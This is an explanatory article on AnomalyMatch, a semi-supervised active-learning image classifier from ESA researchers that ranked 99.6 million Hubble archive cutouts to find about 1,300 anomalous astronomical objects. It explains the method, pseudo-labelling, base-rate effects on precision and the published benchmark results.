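# AnomalyMatch and the search for rare objects in the Hubble archive

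## What was reported, and why rare objects are hard to find

David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency (ESA) built AnomalyMatch, a program that ranks telescope images by how unusual the objects in them look. They ran it on 99.6 million cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive, the public collection of processed images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Each cutout is a small square image of one catalogued source and its immediate surroundings. They wrote in CERN Courier's *A thousand anomalies hiding in plain sight* (2026) that the program scored all the cutouts in two and a half days on a single graphics processor. The highest-scoring images were then inspected by eye.

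ESA and NASA announced the results on 27 January 2026. ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026) reported nearly 1,400 anomalous objects, more than 800 of them new to the scientific literature. NASA's *AI Unlocks Hundreds of Cosmic Anomalies in Hubble Archive* put the total at "more than 1,300". Most were galaxies colliding or passing close to one another, and several dozen fitted no known category. Both releases draw on the journal article *Identifying astrophysical anomalies in 99.6 million source cutouts* (O'Ryan and Gómez, 2025), which lists 1,339 objects, 811 of them without an associated publication. The 1,339 include 163 that O'Ryan classed as ordinary after looking at them.

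The work was about eight months old when it was announced. O'Ryan and Gómez posted a preprint in May 2025. The journal *Astronomy & Astrophysics* received the manuscript on 14 May, accepted it on 13 October 2025 and published it as volume 704, article A227, with a 2025 date. ESA's *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* (2026) gives the day of the press release as the publication date. This appears to be a mistake, since Scientific American's *AI reveals 800 never-before-seen ‘cosmic anomalies’ in old Hubble images* places publication in the month before. A companion paper, *AnomalyMatch* by Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues (2025), describes the method and how it was tested. It also went online in May 2025 but was not accepted until 15 June 2026, nearly five months after the press releases.

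### What counts as an anomaly

O'Ryan and Gómez use "anomaly" to mean an astronomical object whose shape differs notably from that of the general population. In other fields, the word can refer to a bad reading from a spacecraft sensor or the effect of a faulty instrument. A galaxy with an ordinary shape and a bizarre spectrum would not qualify under their definition. They class image faults as "nominal", however odd they look, along with ordinary galaxies and dense fields of stars. In practice, whoever labels the images judges how much difference is "notable".

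Some rare objects allow measurements that ordinary ones do not. In a gravitational lens, a foreground galaxy's gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into an arc or ring, so astronomers can measure the nearer galaxy's mass and study a magnified image of the farther one. An edge-on protoplanetary disk gives a side view of the planet-forming gas and dust around a young star. Published samples contain no more than about 25 of these disks.

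Small samples limit what astronomers can conclude about rare objects. Acevedo Barroso, Clément and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Searching for strong lensing by late-type galaxies in UNIONS*, which uses a survey of the northern sky. Astronomers know of roughly 20,000 candidate lenses, but only about a hundred have a late-type galaxy (a spiral or similar disc) as the foreground object. That is too few to settle whether late-type galaxies form stars in the same mix of masses as elliptical galaxies do.

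### Why looking by eye does not scale

Astronomers have mostly found rare objects by luck or by patient inspection. Chance finds are possible with Hubble because astronomers request each exposure for a particular target, and the frame also captures whatever lies around and behind it. But somebody has to notice the unusual object, and the person who requested the exposure is usually studying something else.

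Experts who search deliberately are more reliable, but they don't have time to inspect every image. At one second per image, 99.6 million images would take about 3.2 years without a break, or nine and a half years at eight hours a day, and one second is not long to spot a faint arc. The Hubble set is 830 times as large as the one three astronomers inspected for the UNIONS search. They divided 120,000 randomly chosen images between them and viewed them in mosaics, many at a time. They then re-examined the promising ones individually and did a final round of inspection together.

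The other traditional approach is to use volunteers. Galaxy Zoo, a long-running web project, asks members of the public to classify galaxies and collects many opinions on each image so that the share of votes is meaningful. In *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS*, Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues (2021) estimated that collecting 40 opinions on each of 314,000 galaxies would have taken around eight years. At the same rate, the Hubble cutouts would take about 2,500 years.

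In *Galaxy Zoo*, Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent round that took tens of thousands of volunteers more than six months to classify 47,347 images, even with a machine classifier helping on two thirds of them. They started with about 350,000 sources but dropped the fainter ones because volunteers would have spent most of their time marking featureless blobs as featureless. That was a sensible way to keep volunteers interested, but it is a poor way to search an archive for faint, unusual objects.

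Volunteers are good at some of this work. That same round turned up 51 new gravitational lenses, and *Gems of the Galaxy Zoos* (2022) describes a Hubble observing programme that grew partly out of strange galaxies volunteers had identified. Pearson and colleagues say people can spot things that perhaps nobody has seen before. But people differ over what "odd" means, so Gómez and colleagues warn that instructions to both volunteers and experts need special care.

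### Classifiers, labels and training

AnomalyMatch scores images with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that uses millions of adjustable numbers to turn an image's pixel values into an output. In a classifier, the output is a score for each category. Training means feeding in images with known answers, comparing each output with the known answer, and adjusting the numbers to shrink the error. For example, if a picture of two colliding galaxies scores 0.2 on a scale where 1 means "anomaly", training adjusts the numbers until the picture scores closer to 1. Ideally, other pictures of collisions then score closer to 1 too. AnomalyMatch's anomaly score runs from 0 to 1 but is not a probability. O’Ryan and Gómez did not calibrate it and used it only to rank images.

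A labelled image is one that comes with the answer, such as a cutout that an astronomer has marked "anomaly", while an unlabelled image has no such mark. Supervised learning trains only on labelled images, and it works well when there are plenty of them. Acevedo Barroso and colleagues say that a network trained from scratch needs tens of thousands of examples, but only about a hundred lenses of the type they were looking for were known. They made up the difference with simulated lenses, which is common practice in the field. However, a network trained on simulated lenses around one kind of galaxy tends to miss real lenses around other kinds. They write that it is still an open question how much simulations affect a search overall.

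Gómez and colleagues estimate that starting from a network already trained on other pictures reduces the number of examples needed to a few hundred, but many catalogues of rare objects contain fewer. O'Ryan and Gómez first looked for edge-on protoplanetary disks, for which they had three labelled examples.

Unsupervised learning needs no labels. The program groups images by resemblance, and any image that falls outside the groups becomes a candidate. Given a thousand spiral galaxies, a thousand ellipticals and one ring galaxy, it might well leave the ring galaxy on its own. It might just as well isolate a picture with a camera fault, because the procedure can't distinguish interesting images from merely unusual ones. These methods also tend to work poorly on images, because resemblance between images is hard to define.

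Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. MSMatch, an earlier program that Gómez wrote with Gabriele Meoni, used as few as five labelled examples per class and thousands of unlabelled images to classify satellite photographs about as accurately as supervised methods. AnomalyMatch builds on MSMatch and learns from unlabelled images partly by training on its own high-confidence classifications.

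In active learning, the program selects some images, a person labels them, and training resumes with the added labels. Walmsley and colleagues asked volunteers to label the galaxies on which slightly altered versions of their network confidently disagreed, since those labels should improve the network most. AnomalyMatch instead shows the user the images with the highest anomaly scores. If many star fields appear near the top of the list, the user marks them nominal, and they should rank lower after the next round of training.

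### Why rare objects bring so many false alarms

Suppose an archive holds 100 anomalies, and a classifier flags 120 images, 90 of which are anomalies. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are anomalies, is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Its recall, the share of all the anomalies that it flagged, is 90%. Astronomers who search for gravitational lenses often call these purity and completeness. Flagging more images raises recall and usually lowers precision.

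Precision also depends on how common anomalies are. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal images, and it processes a million images from each of two archives.

| | 1 anomaly in 100 images | 1 anomaly in 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies present | 10,000 | 100 |
| Anomalies flagged | 9,000 | 90 |
| Normal images flagged | 990 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | about 90% | about 8% |

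The classifier is identical in both columns, and so, near enough, is the number of false alarms. Only the supply of true anomalies has changed. Write *p* for the fraction of images that are anomalous, *r* for recall and *f* for the fraction of normal images wrongly flagged. Then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, *f* must be even smaller. To get back to 90% precision in the second archive, the classifier could flag no more than one normal image in 100,000, a hundredfold improvement. Acevedo Barroso and colleagues consider a harsher case, with one lens per 10,000 galaxies and a network that catches every lens and correctly rejects 99% of everything else. About 1% of the images this network flags are lenses. The researchers call the tendency to expect a higher percentage the base rate fallacy, and regard it as probably the main limitation of automated lens searches.

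Real networks can do much worse than the 0.1% in the table. In *Reducing False Positives in Strong-Lens Searches*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested theirs on images from the Kilo-Degree Survey, with the threshold set to accept 90% of known lens candidates. The two best single networks wrongly flagged 1.6% and 2.0% of non-lenses. Combining seven networks, under a rule that gives an image a high score only when the networks broadly agree, reduced this to 0.7%. Tests on simulated lenses had shown no clear advantage for the combinations over the best single networks. An error rate of 0.7% across 99.6 million images would mean about 700,000 false alarms. This is only a rough guide to the scale, because ground-based images are blurrier than Hubble's and a lens search is narrower than a search for anything odd.

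The errors are also systematic. Spiral arms, interacting galaxies and compact blue sources can all resemble a lensed arc, and a network that gives one such galaxy a high score is likely to give similar galaxies high scores too. These look-alikes rank near the top, among the real lenses, where a stricter threshold may not remove them, so a person has to inspect the candidates.

O'Ryan and Gómez therefore took the 5,000 highest-scoring cutouts instead of setting a threshold. They removed repeated views of the same objects, and O'Ryan classified the rest. This fixed the amount of human work in advance, whatever the false-alarm rate, but ignored any anomaly ranked lower. Recall is hard to estimate because it depends on the anomalies a search misses as well as the ones it finds. The UNIONS team could estimate theirs because they had inspected those 120,000 random images by eye. They estimated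 that their search found around 60% of the bright, good-quality edge-on candidates in the data. O'Ryan and Gómez write that they do not know how often anomalies occur in the Hubble cutouts, so there is no recall figure for the archive search.

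## How AnomalyMatch learns from a few examples

AnomalyMatch trains its network with a modified version of FixMatch, an algorithm from Google Research that combines two older ways of using unlabelled images (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020). In pseudo-labelling, the program assigns a label to an unlabelled image and then trains on that label as if a person had supplied it. Consistency training teaches the network to score an image the same way after someone flips or dims it, since a photograph of a horse still shows a horse after either change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, a network trained with FixMatch on 250 labelled photographs and many unlabelled ones classified about 95% of new images correctly, compared with about 60% for training on the 250 labelled photographs alone.

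In *MSMatch*, Gómez and Meoni (2021) applied the procedure to satellite and aerial images of land. They switched to EfficientNet, a family of compact image networks, and added support for images with more than three colour channels. On EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images in ten categories such as river and forest, they reached 94.5% accuracy with five labelled images per category, compared with 40.8% without the unlabelled images. With 300 labels per category, the gap shrank to about four percentage points, so the unlabelled images help most when labels are scarce.

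Five labels were too few for some categories. In a set of aerial photographs, the model mistook 28% of dense residential areas for medium-density ones and another 28% for mobile home parks. Gómez and Meoni suggested that a user could label more images from the categories the model handled badly. AnomalyMatch, which Gómez and colleagues describe in the companion paper, uses a version of this idea in which a person adds labels between rounds of training.

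### Two classes and a small network

FixMatch and MSMatch sort images into many categories, but AnomalyMatch uses only two, anomaly and nominal. A ring galaxy and a gravitational lens both get the anomaly label. This suits an astronomer with three examples, which are probably too few to divide into further categories. But the anomaly class then has to cover objects that may look nothing alike, which Gómez and colleagues list as a limitation for collections with very varied anomalies.

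The network is EfficientNet-Lite0, a small member of the EfficientNet family. EfficientNet's designers enlarge or shrink a network by jointly changing the number of layers, the number of features each layer calculates, and the resolution of the input image. A small network saves a lot of time over 100 million images, and the MSMatch results suggest that it may lose little accuracy. On EuroSAT, with 250 labels, a network with 12 million adjustable numbers scored 96.9% and one with 5.3 million scored 96.8%. But EuroSAT has only ten categories, and Gómez and Meoni thought the larger networks might be too big for the problem.

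AnomalyMatch starts with a version of this network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Learning to tell pianos from oranges requires picking out edges, curves and textures, which are useful for galaxies too. AnomalyMatch then adjusts every layer, not just the last one. It also resizes each image to a fixed size, 224 pixels on a side in the published tests and 150 for Hubble. Shrinking an image too far can erase the thin arc that made it interesting, and in the software's documentation Gómez and colleagues advise against going below 96 pixels.

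When very few of the training images are anomalies, a network can score well without learning to find them. One of the tests began with five labelled anomalies and 495 labelled nominal images. A network that classified every image as nominal would be right about 99% of the time but would find no anomalies. AnomalyMatch therefore oversamples the anomalies, drawing them more often than their share of the images. By default, each training step uses 16 labelled images. If the program drew them evenly from the 500, an anomaly would appear about once every six steps. Gómez and colleagues weight the draw by how often each class occurs. If the weights balance the classes exactly, about eight of the 16 images in each step will be anomalies, repeatedly drawn from the same five.

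The program can't oversample anomalies among the unlabelled images, because nobody knows which ones they are. By default, it uses five unlabelled images for every labelled one, or 80 per iteration. In an archive with one anomaly per 10,000 images, an unlabelled anomaly would turn up about once in 125 iterations. The network would therefore learn mostly what ordinary cutouts look like from the unlabelled images, and nearly everything it learned about anomalies would come from the labelled ones.

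### Weak and strong alterations

AnomalyMatch makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image. The weak copy has minor changes, such as a horizontal flip or a slight crop. The strong copy has a random selection of much larger changes, including rotation, shearing, shifting, adjustments to brightness and contrast, and solarisation, which inverts the brighter pixels. Gómez and colleagues started from the list of changes used in MSMatch, which rotated images by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted them by up to 30% of their width.

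The network scores the weak copy first. The image gets the pseudo-label "anomaly" if the score is at least 0.95, and "nominal" if it is 0.05 or less, since the network then gives "nominal" at least 0.95. The program ignores images with scores in between for that iteration. For an image with a pseudo-label, the network also scores the strong copy, and training pushes that score towards the pseudo-label.

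The weak copy is easier to classify than the strong one, so the network's label for it is more likely to be right. The network can match that label on the strong copy only by relying on features that the heavier distortion leaves intact. If both copies were easy, training would mostly reinforce predictions the network already makes.

Sohn and colleagues tested training without this difference. With strong alterations on both copies, training broke down early. With weak alterations on both, accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely better than random guessing among its ten categories. Leaving the first copy unaltered caused the network to overfit to its own guesses.

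A galaxy has no right way up, so an image of a merger still shows a merger after it is flipped or rotated. Shearing is less obviously harmless, because it can make a round galaxy look elongated, and AnomalyMatch is supposed to find objects by their shape. Sohn and colleagues accept that heavily altered images are almost certainly unlike any real ones, but cite earlier work in which such images helped. Gómez and colleagues report no test of which alterations work best on telescope images.

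The 0.95 threshold also comes from FixMatch. Sohn and colleagues tried several values on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, and these are some of their results at the end of training:

| Threshold | Unlabelled images used | Pseudo-labels that were wrong | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

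A stricter threshold gives more accurate pseudo-labels but fewer of them. A threshold of 0.95 gave the best results, though the differences between 0.95 and 0.99 were small and were measured with only one set of labelled images. Sohn and colleagues concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than the quantity.

### The loss

Training needs a single number to reduce, called the loss. In AnomalyMatch it has two parts:

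L = L_sup + λ · L_unsup

L_sup is the average penalty for the network's errors on the labelled images in the current iteration. L_unsup is the equivalent for unlabelled images, with pseudo-labels in place of labels. Gómez and colleagues set λ, the weight on L_unsup, to 1.

The loss for a single image is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative natural logarithm of the network's score for the correct label. If an image with anomaly score *s* is labelled "anomaly", the loss is −ln(*s*). If the label is "nominal", the loss is −ln(1 − *s*). The loss is zero for a perfect answer and large for a confident wrong one. For example, a labelled anomaly has a loss of 0.01 if it scores 0.99 and 2.3 if it scores 0.10.

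Take one labelled anomaly that scores 0.70. Its cost is −ln(0.70) = 0.357, and as it is the only labelled image in this small example, L_sup is 0.357. Now add three unlabelled images:

| Image | Score of weak copy | Pseudo-label | Score of strong copy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | anomaly | 0.60 | −ln(0.60) = 0.511 |
| B | 0.80 | none | not needed | 0 |
| C | 0.02 | nominal | 0.10 | −ln(0.90) = 0.105 |

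L_unsup is the average over all three images, (0.511 + 0 + 0.105) / 3 = 0.205. The total loss is 0.357 + 0.205 = 0.562. Training then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce this total, which should raise the scores of the labelled anomaly and the strong copy of A, and lower the score of the strong copy of C.

Image B contributes zero loss, but the average still includes it. Without it, L_unsup would be 0.308. Early in training, few images usually pass the threshold, so the unlabelled part of the loss stays small while the network is unreliable and grows as more images pass. Designers of similar algorithms often increase λ by hand during training to get this effect, but Sohn and colleagues found that they didn't need to.

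Gómez and colleagues write that they chose λ = 1, the value Sohn and colleagues used in most of their tests, to emphasise the unlabelled images. The emphasis is fairly modest because each part of the loss is an average. With 16 labelled and 80 unlabelled images, even an unlabelled image that passes the threshold carries a fifth of the weight of a labelled one.

### Using the program

A user starts with a folder of images and a file that labels a few of them. The interface runs in a Jupyter notebook, a web page that can execute code. The user sets sliders for the number of iterations and unlabelled images, then presses "Train".

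When training finishes, AnomalyMatch scores the pool of unlabelled images it has loaded and displays the one with the highest score. The user can adjust the brightness and contrast to bring out faint detail, then press "Anomalous" or "Nominal", which adds the image to the labelled set. A "Remember" button saves the image's name to a separate file for later. The user reviews as many images as seems worthwhile, then trains again. The user can also remove a label, which is useful because an object that looked strange in the first round may look ordinary after fifty more like it.

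If the user sets aside some labelled images as a test set, the interface also plots how well the scores separate anomalies from nominal images and shows the worst mistakes. These plots are less reliable when the test set is small. If the user has only five labelled anomalies, setting aside a fifth of them puts just one in the test set.

Once the results look good enough, the user presses "Evaluate Search Dir", and the program scores the whole collection and saves a ranked list. The earlier labelling rounds use a much smaller pool, which held 10,000 images in the published tests. (The CERN Courier article describes the model as ranking all the images after every cycle, which seems to be a simplification.) If one image in 10,000 is an anomaly, a pool of that size contains about one, so a user looking for something that rare will probably have to load several pools to find new examples, though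 any pool will have plenty of nominal images to label.

The program saves the labels, settings, trained network and each round's scores, so another person can see how the ranking changed. It can also score a collection from a script, without the interface.

Gómez and colleagues set up the code repository under ESA's GitHub account on 28 March 2025. In their first preprint, that May, they promised to release the source code once ESA had completed its licensing process. The code was public by the time of the accepted version, and the tests in that paper used version 1.1.0. On an early front page for the project, they gave the licence as "ESA permissive". This is ESA's own licence, which GitHub lists as "other" rather than as a standard licence. The copyright notice allows copying, modification and distribution only on the terms in the licence file. The program also runs on ESA Datalabs, an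 online platform where astronomers can work on ESA's archives without downloading them.

### Why training rounds are short

Gómez and Meoni trained each EuroSAT model for 500,000 iterations, which took up to 48 hours on one graphics processor. The tests of AnomalyMatch used 100 iterations per round, and the software's default is 200. Short rounds let a person who has just labelled twenty images see the effect without waiting two days, and Gómez and colleagues also found that longer rounds made the results worse.

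The problem is overfitting, where a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. In the earlier example, with five labelled anomalies and evenly balanced draws, each anomaly would appear about 160 times in 100 iterations and about 800 times in 500. If one of the five lay beside a bright star, the network could learn to treat bright stars as a sign of an anomaly. More training would strengthen this mistake, but adding five labelled anomalies without bright stars might correct it.

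Gómez and colleagues compared rounds of 50, 100, 250 and 500 iterations. After 50 iterations per round, 75% of the images in the top 1% of the ranking were anomalies, compared with 70% after 100 and 68% after 250 or 500. They write that performance peaks at around 100, but 50 did better on every measure where the results differed. Their case for short rounds looks right, and the best length may be shorter than the one they chose. Some of the difference could be due to chance, since they tried few random starting points and acknowledge that results vary with them.

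AnomalyMatch also guards against overfitting with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing large. Sohn and colleagues found that a penalty ten times too strong or too weak could lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more when labels were scarce. AnomalyMatch uses the value that worked best in MSMatch. Gómez and colleagues also took other settings from that line of work, and describe their own investigation of these settings as very minimal.

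### When pseudo-labels are wrong

Suppose that image A in the example, whose weak copy scored 0.97, is really a dense field of stars. The loss is the same, so training still pushes the score of its strong copy towards 1. Other star fields then tend to score higher as well. Some pass 0.95, receive the same wrong pseudo-label, and push the scores up further. Machine-learning researchers call this confirmation bias. The threshold reduces it by excluding doubtful cases, but it doesn't exclude mistakes that score above 0.95, such as image A.

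The FixMatch results probably make the threshold look safer than it is for rare objects. Only 3.5% of the pseudo-labels were wrong on CIFAR-10, but its ten categories are equally common. In the earlier example of an archive with one anomaly in 10,000 images, only about 8% of the flagged images were anomalies. If the 0.95 threshold did equally well there, almost all the pseudo-labels would be correct, because almost all of them would be "nominal", but more than 90% of the "anomaly" pseudo-labels would be wrong. Gómez and colleagues do not report AnomalyMatch's pseudo-label error rate, so it is hard to know how close this is to what happens in practice.

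The labelling rounds are meant to catch these errors. Star fields that score too high reach the top of the list, and once the user marks a few as nominal, those labels help lower the scores of the other false detections. Gómez and colleagues say that image faults drop to low scores after only one or two labelled examples, but none of their controlled tests measured this directly.

Errors in the other direction are harder to catch. If an unlabelled ring galaxy scores 0.02, it gets the pseudo-label "nominal", and training pushes its score down further, leaving it near the bottom of the ranking among thousands of ordinary galaxies. Something like this may have happened in a test on Galaxy Zoo galaxies, where AnomalyMatch gave low scores to ring galaxies that volunteers had called odd. Gómez and colleagues think the labelled images probably contained no ring galaxies. They advise users to check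 the model's mistakes, and the interface can sort images from the lowest score upwards. But the list of worst mistakes covers only labelled images, so it can't reveal a type of object that nobody has labelled. To find one among the low scores, the user would have to search through ordinary galaxies by eye, which AnomalyMatch is meant to make unnecessary.

The user can make mistakes too. The published tests simulated a person who never mislabels an image, and Gómez and colleagues expect some loss of accuracy with real users. A wrong label from a person could do more damage than a wrong pseudo-label, because it stays in the labelled set until someone removes it, while the program keeps recalculating pseudo-labels. If there are only five labelled anomalies, one mislabelled image among them also makes up a fifth of what the network learns about anomalies from labels.

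The results also depend heavily on which examples the user starts with. Sohn and colleagues tried FixMatch with a single labelled photograph per category. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 85% across four random sets of photographs, with the model trained several times on each set. When they chose the most typical photographs, median accuracy was 78%. When they chose the least typical, the model scored 10%, the same as guessing. This could be a problem in a search for anomalies, because a user's few examples may be unusual even for their type. O’Ryan and Gómez had a favourable case in edge-on protoplanetary disks, which share a distinctive shape that they compare to a hamburger or a butterfly.

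### How this differs from looking for outliers

Many other anomaly-finding programs first reduce each image to a list of numbers, or features, such as how elongated the object is and how concentrated its light is. They then look for objects with unusual features. One common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the objects at random, for example by separating those more elongated than some random value from the rest. An object that ends up alone after only a few splits is an outlier.

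Astronomaly, which Lochner and Bassett introduced in 2021, combines this kind of outlier search with active learning. The user rates the outliers, and the program uses the ratings to favour the kind of object the user wants. A later extension, *Astronomaly Protege*, uses a neural network to learn features without labels from radio images taken by the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa. It then uses a small amount of human labelling to guide its recommendations.

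When the features are fixed in advance, labels can change the ranking but not the features. If none of those features distinguishes a faint lensed arc from a spiral arm, more labels won't separate them. AnomalyMatch works directly from the pixels and adjusts the whole network after each round of labelling, so new labels can change which features it uses. But it needs at least one labelled anomaly to begin with. An outlier search can start without any, which is an advantage when the astronomer doesn't know what there is to find.

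O'Ryan and Gómez had a particular reason to avoid a pure outlier search. The Hubble Source Catalogue, which they used to place the cutouts, records some dense star fields as single extended objects. These look very different from galaxies, so an outlier search might well rank them highly. AnomalyMatch does not automatically rank an image higher for being unusual.

The two approaches overlap more in practice than in theory. O'Ryan and Gómez set out to find edge-on disks, but the model also gave high scores to mergers and lenses. They labelled those as anomalies too, and the search gradually widened to many kinds of object. In the direct comparison on the Galaxy Zoo images, AnomalyMatch and Astronomaly performed about equally well overall.

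## Controlled tests on images with known answers

The archive search has no recall figure, but in a controlled test every image is already labeled, so testers can count the missed anomalies. Gómez and colleagues ran AnomalyMatch on three labeled collections. It did very well on photographs of everyday objects and on most of the galaxy types they tried, but much worse on galaxies that volunteers had called odd. That last test is the most like a real search, and it appears only in the accepted paper, not in the first preprint.

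### How to score a ranking

Precision and recall both depend on how far down the list the user looks. AUROC and AUPRC each reduce the whole list to one number. Write *r* for recall and *f* for the fraction of nominal images wrongly flagged, as before. Both rise from 0 to 1 as the user moves down the list, and

AUROC = ∫₀¹ *r* d*f*

AUPRC = ∫₀¹ precision d*r*

AUROC is the area under a graph of *r* against *f*. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly ranks above a randomly chosen nominal image, so a random ranking scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUPRC is the area under a graph of precision against recall. A perfect ranking also scores 1 here, but a random one scores about the fraction of images that are anomalies, which is 0.01 if 1% of them are.

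The third measure, detection efficiency, is recall at a fixed depth:

efficiency at *p*% = (anomalies in the top *p*% of the list / all anomalies) × 100%

Suppose a ranked list of ten images has two anomalies, in first and fourth place. None of the eight nominal images ranks above the first anomaly, and two rank above the second. These fractions, 0 and 0.25, average 0.125, so AUROC is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. Precision is 1 at the first anomaly and 2/4 at the second, so AUPRC is their average, 0.75. Efficiency at 20% is 50%, because the top two images include one of the two anomalies.

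For most results, Gómez and colleagues report precision in the top 0.1% and 1% of the list instead of efficiency. The two measures can differ greatly. If a quarter of all images are anomalies and the top 1% of the list contains nothing else, precision there is 100% but efficiency is 4%.

### The set-up and the main results

Each test had three training cycles of 100 iterations. After a cycle, the simulation labelled the ten highest-scoring anomalies and the ten highest-scoring nominal images and added them to the training set. The totals in the paper are consistent with two such additions before the final ranking, so a model that started with five labelled anomalies finished with 25.

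This simulation makes active learning easier than it is for a real user. It could pick out ten anomalies however far down the list they were, while a real user has to scroll until they find ten. Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that real users will usually find nominal examples much more easily than anomalies.

| Collection | Share of anomalies | Labels at start (anomaly / nominal) | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision in top 1% |
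|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1% | 5 / 495 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 76% |
| GalaxyMNIST | 25% | 10 / 30 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 94% |
| Galaxy Zoo 2 | 1.5% | 200 / 200 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 25% |
| Galaxy Zoo 2 | 1.5% | 100 / 100 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Galaxy Zoo 2 | 1.5% | 6 / 394 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 12% |

The first two rows are averages over several choices of anomaly, and the Galaxy Zoo rows are averages over nine random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run.

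### Photographs of everyday objects

miniImageNet has 65,000 colour photographs in 100 categories of 650. Gómez and colleagues chose guitars, hourglasses, printers, pianos and oranges, and treated each in turn as the anomaly, with the other 99 categories as nominal.

In all five runs, the 100 highest-scoring photographs were all anomalies. The top 1,000 held 517 of the remaining 625 on average, or 83%, where a random 1,000 would hold about ten. Guitars were the hardest to find, with 474 in the top 1,000, and printers were the easiest, with 537. (The figures in the paper don't always match. The AUPRC for hourglasses is 0.80, 0.83 or 0.84 depending on where one looks, but nothing much hangs on this.)

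The labelling rounds contributed little here, since most of the improvement came in the first cycle. Gómez and colleagues suggest this is because the original 500 labels still made up most of the training set at the end.

A larger problem is that the network had already trained on ImageNet, which includes all of miniImageNet. Gómez and colleagues say that the general features learned in pretraining may have inflated the results. The advantage is probably more specific, because the network had likely already learned the test categories, perhaps from some of the same photographs. Finding hourglasses from five examples is much easier for a network that was previously trained to classify them, and the network had no such training on jellyfish galaxies. Gómez and colleagues recommend repeating the test with an untrained network, or with one trained on images from the relevant field.

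### Four types of galaxy

GalaxyMNIST contains 10,000 galaxy images classified by Galaxy Zoo volunteers, 2,500 for each of four shapes. Each shape served in turn as the anomaly.

| Shape treated as the anomaly | AUROC | AUPRC | Anomalies in top 100 | Anomalies in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth and round | 0.98 | 0.95 | 100 | 998 |
| Unbarred spiral | 0.94 | 0.89 | 100 | 988 |
| Edge-on disc | 0.89 | 0.74 | 97 | 851 |
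| Smooth and cigar-shaped | 0.74 | 0.51 | 79 | 643 |

Precision in the top 1% averaged 94% but varied widely between classes. AnomalyMatch separated round galaxies and spirals from the rest almost perfectly, but more than a third of its top 1,000 images for cigar-shaped galaxies showed something else. A random selection would have been 25% correct. A disc seen from the side is also long and thin, and people confuse the two shapes too.

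Gómez and colleagues write that three of the four classes had perfect precision in the top 0.1%, but their table shows two. The top 0.1% is only nine or ten images here, so one mistake makes the difference.

Performance kept improving from cycle to cycle, unlike on miniImageNet. Gómez and colleagues think the anomalies may have been more varied because there were more of them, leaving more to learn. A simpler possible explanation is that the labelling rounds doubled the training set, from 40 labels to 80.

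The GalaxyMNIST test is not really a search for rare objects, because a quarter of the images count as anomalies. Gómez and colleagues defend this proportion by noting that established anomaly-detection benchmarks include similar ones, but in their discussion of limits they call GalaxyMNIST better suited to testing classification. The test does show that the network can learn galaxy shapes from small, blurry images, but it can't show how many false alarms to expect when anomalies are rare.

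### Galaxies that volunteers called odd

The third collection comes from Galaxy Zoo 2, an earlier round of the volunteer project. At least 40 people looked at each of its 61,578 galaxies and answered, among other questions, whether there was anything odd about it. Lochner and Bassett (2020) had used this collection in *Astronomaly* to test their program. They counted a galaxy as an anomaly if more than 90% of its volunteers said yes, which gave 924 anomalies. Gómez and colleagues adopted the same rule.

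The best results came from the training set with 200 anomalies and 200 nominal images. On average, 39 of the top 100 galaxies were anomalies, as were 210 of the top 1,000. With six anomalies and 394 nominal images, the figures fell to 22 and 105. Gómez and colleagues call this second set the more likely one in practice, since astronomers are unlikely to have 200 examples of a rare object. Their table gives its precision as 24% in the top 0.1% and 12% in the top 1%. In the text, they mistakenly give 32% and 19%, which are the averages over all three training sets.

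The random seed mattered more when few anomalies were labelled. With 200 labelled anomalies, AUPRC was 0.17 ± 0.02. With six, it was 0.06 ± 0.03, so the typical variation was half the score.

The ranking has a high AUROC (0.91) but a low AUPRC (0.17) because anomalies are rare. An AUROC of 0.91 means that, on average, 9% of nominal galaxies rank above an anomaly. With about 60,000 nominal galaxies, that is 5,400, and only 704 anomalies remained to be found. After 5,400 nominal galaxies, the precision would be at most 12%, even if all 704 anomalies had been found.

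McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, make the relation exact. For each anomaly, let *f* be the share of nominal images ranked above it and *q* the share of all images ranked at or above it. If *p* is the share of anomalies in the collection, then

AUROC = 1 − average of *f*

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of (*f* / *q*)

In the ten-image example, the first anomaly has *f* = 0, and the second has *f* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.4. The average of *f*/*q* is 0.3125, and 1 − 0.8 × 0.3125 gives 0.75 again. Dividing by *q* makes false alarms near the top count for more, because *q* is small there. Swapping a normal image with an anomaly ranked just below it improves AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but improves AUPRC most near the top.

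McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on how people will use the ranking. They reject the view, held by many researchers, that AUPRC is the better measure whenever one class is rare. In an archive search, people look only at the top of the list and spend time on every false alarm, so AUPRC is more useful than AUROC. Precision among the images a person will inspect is more useful still.

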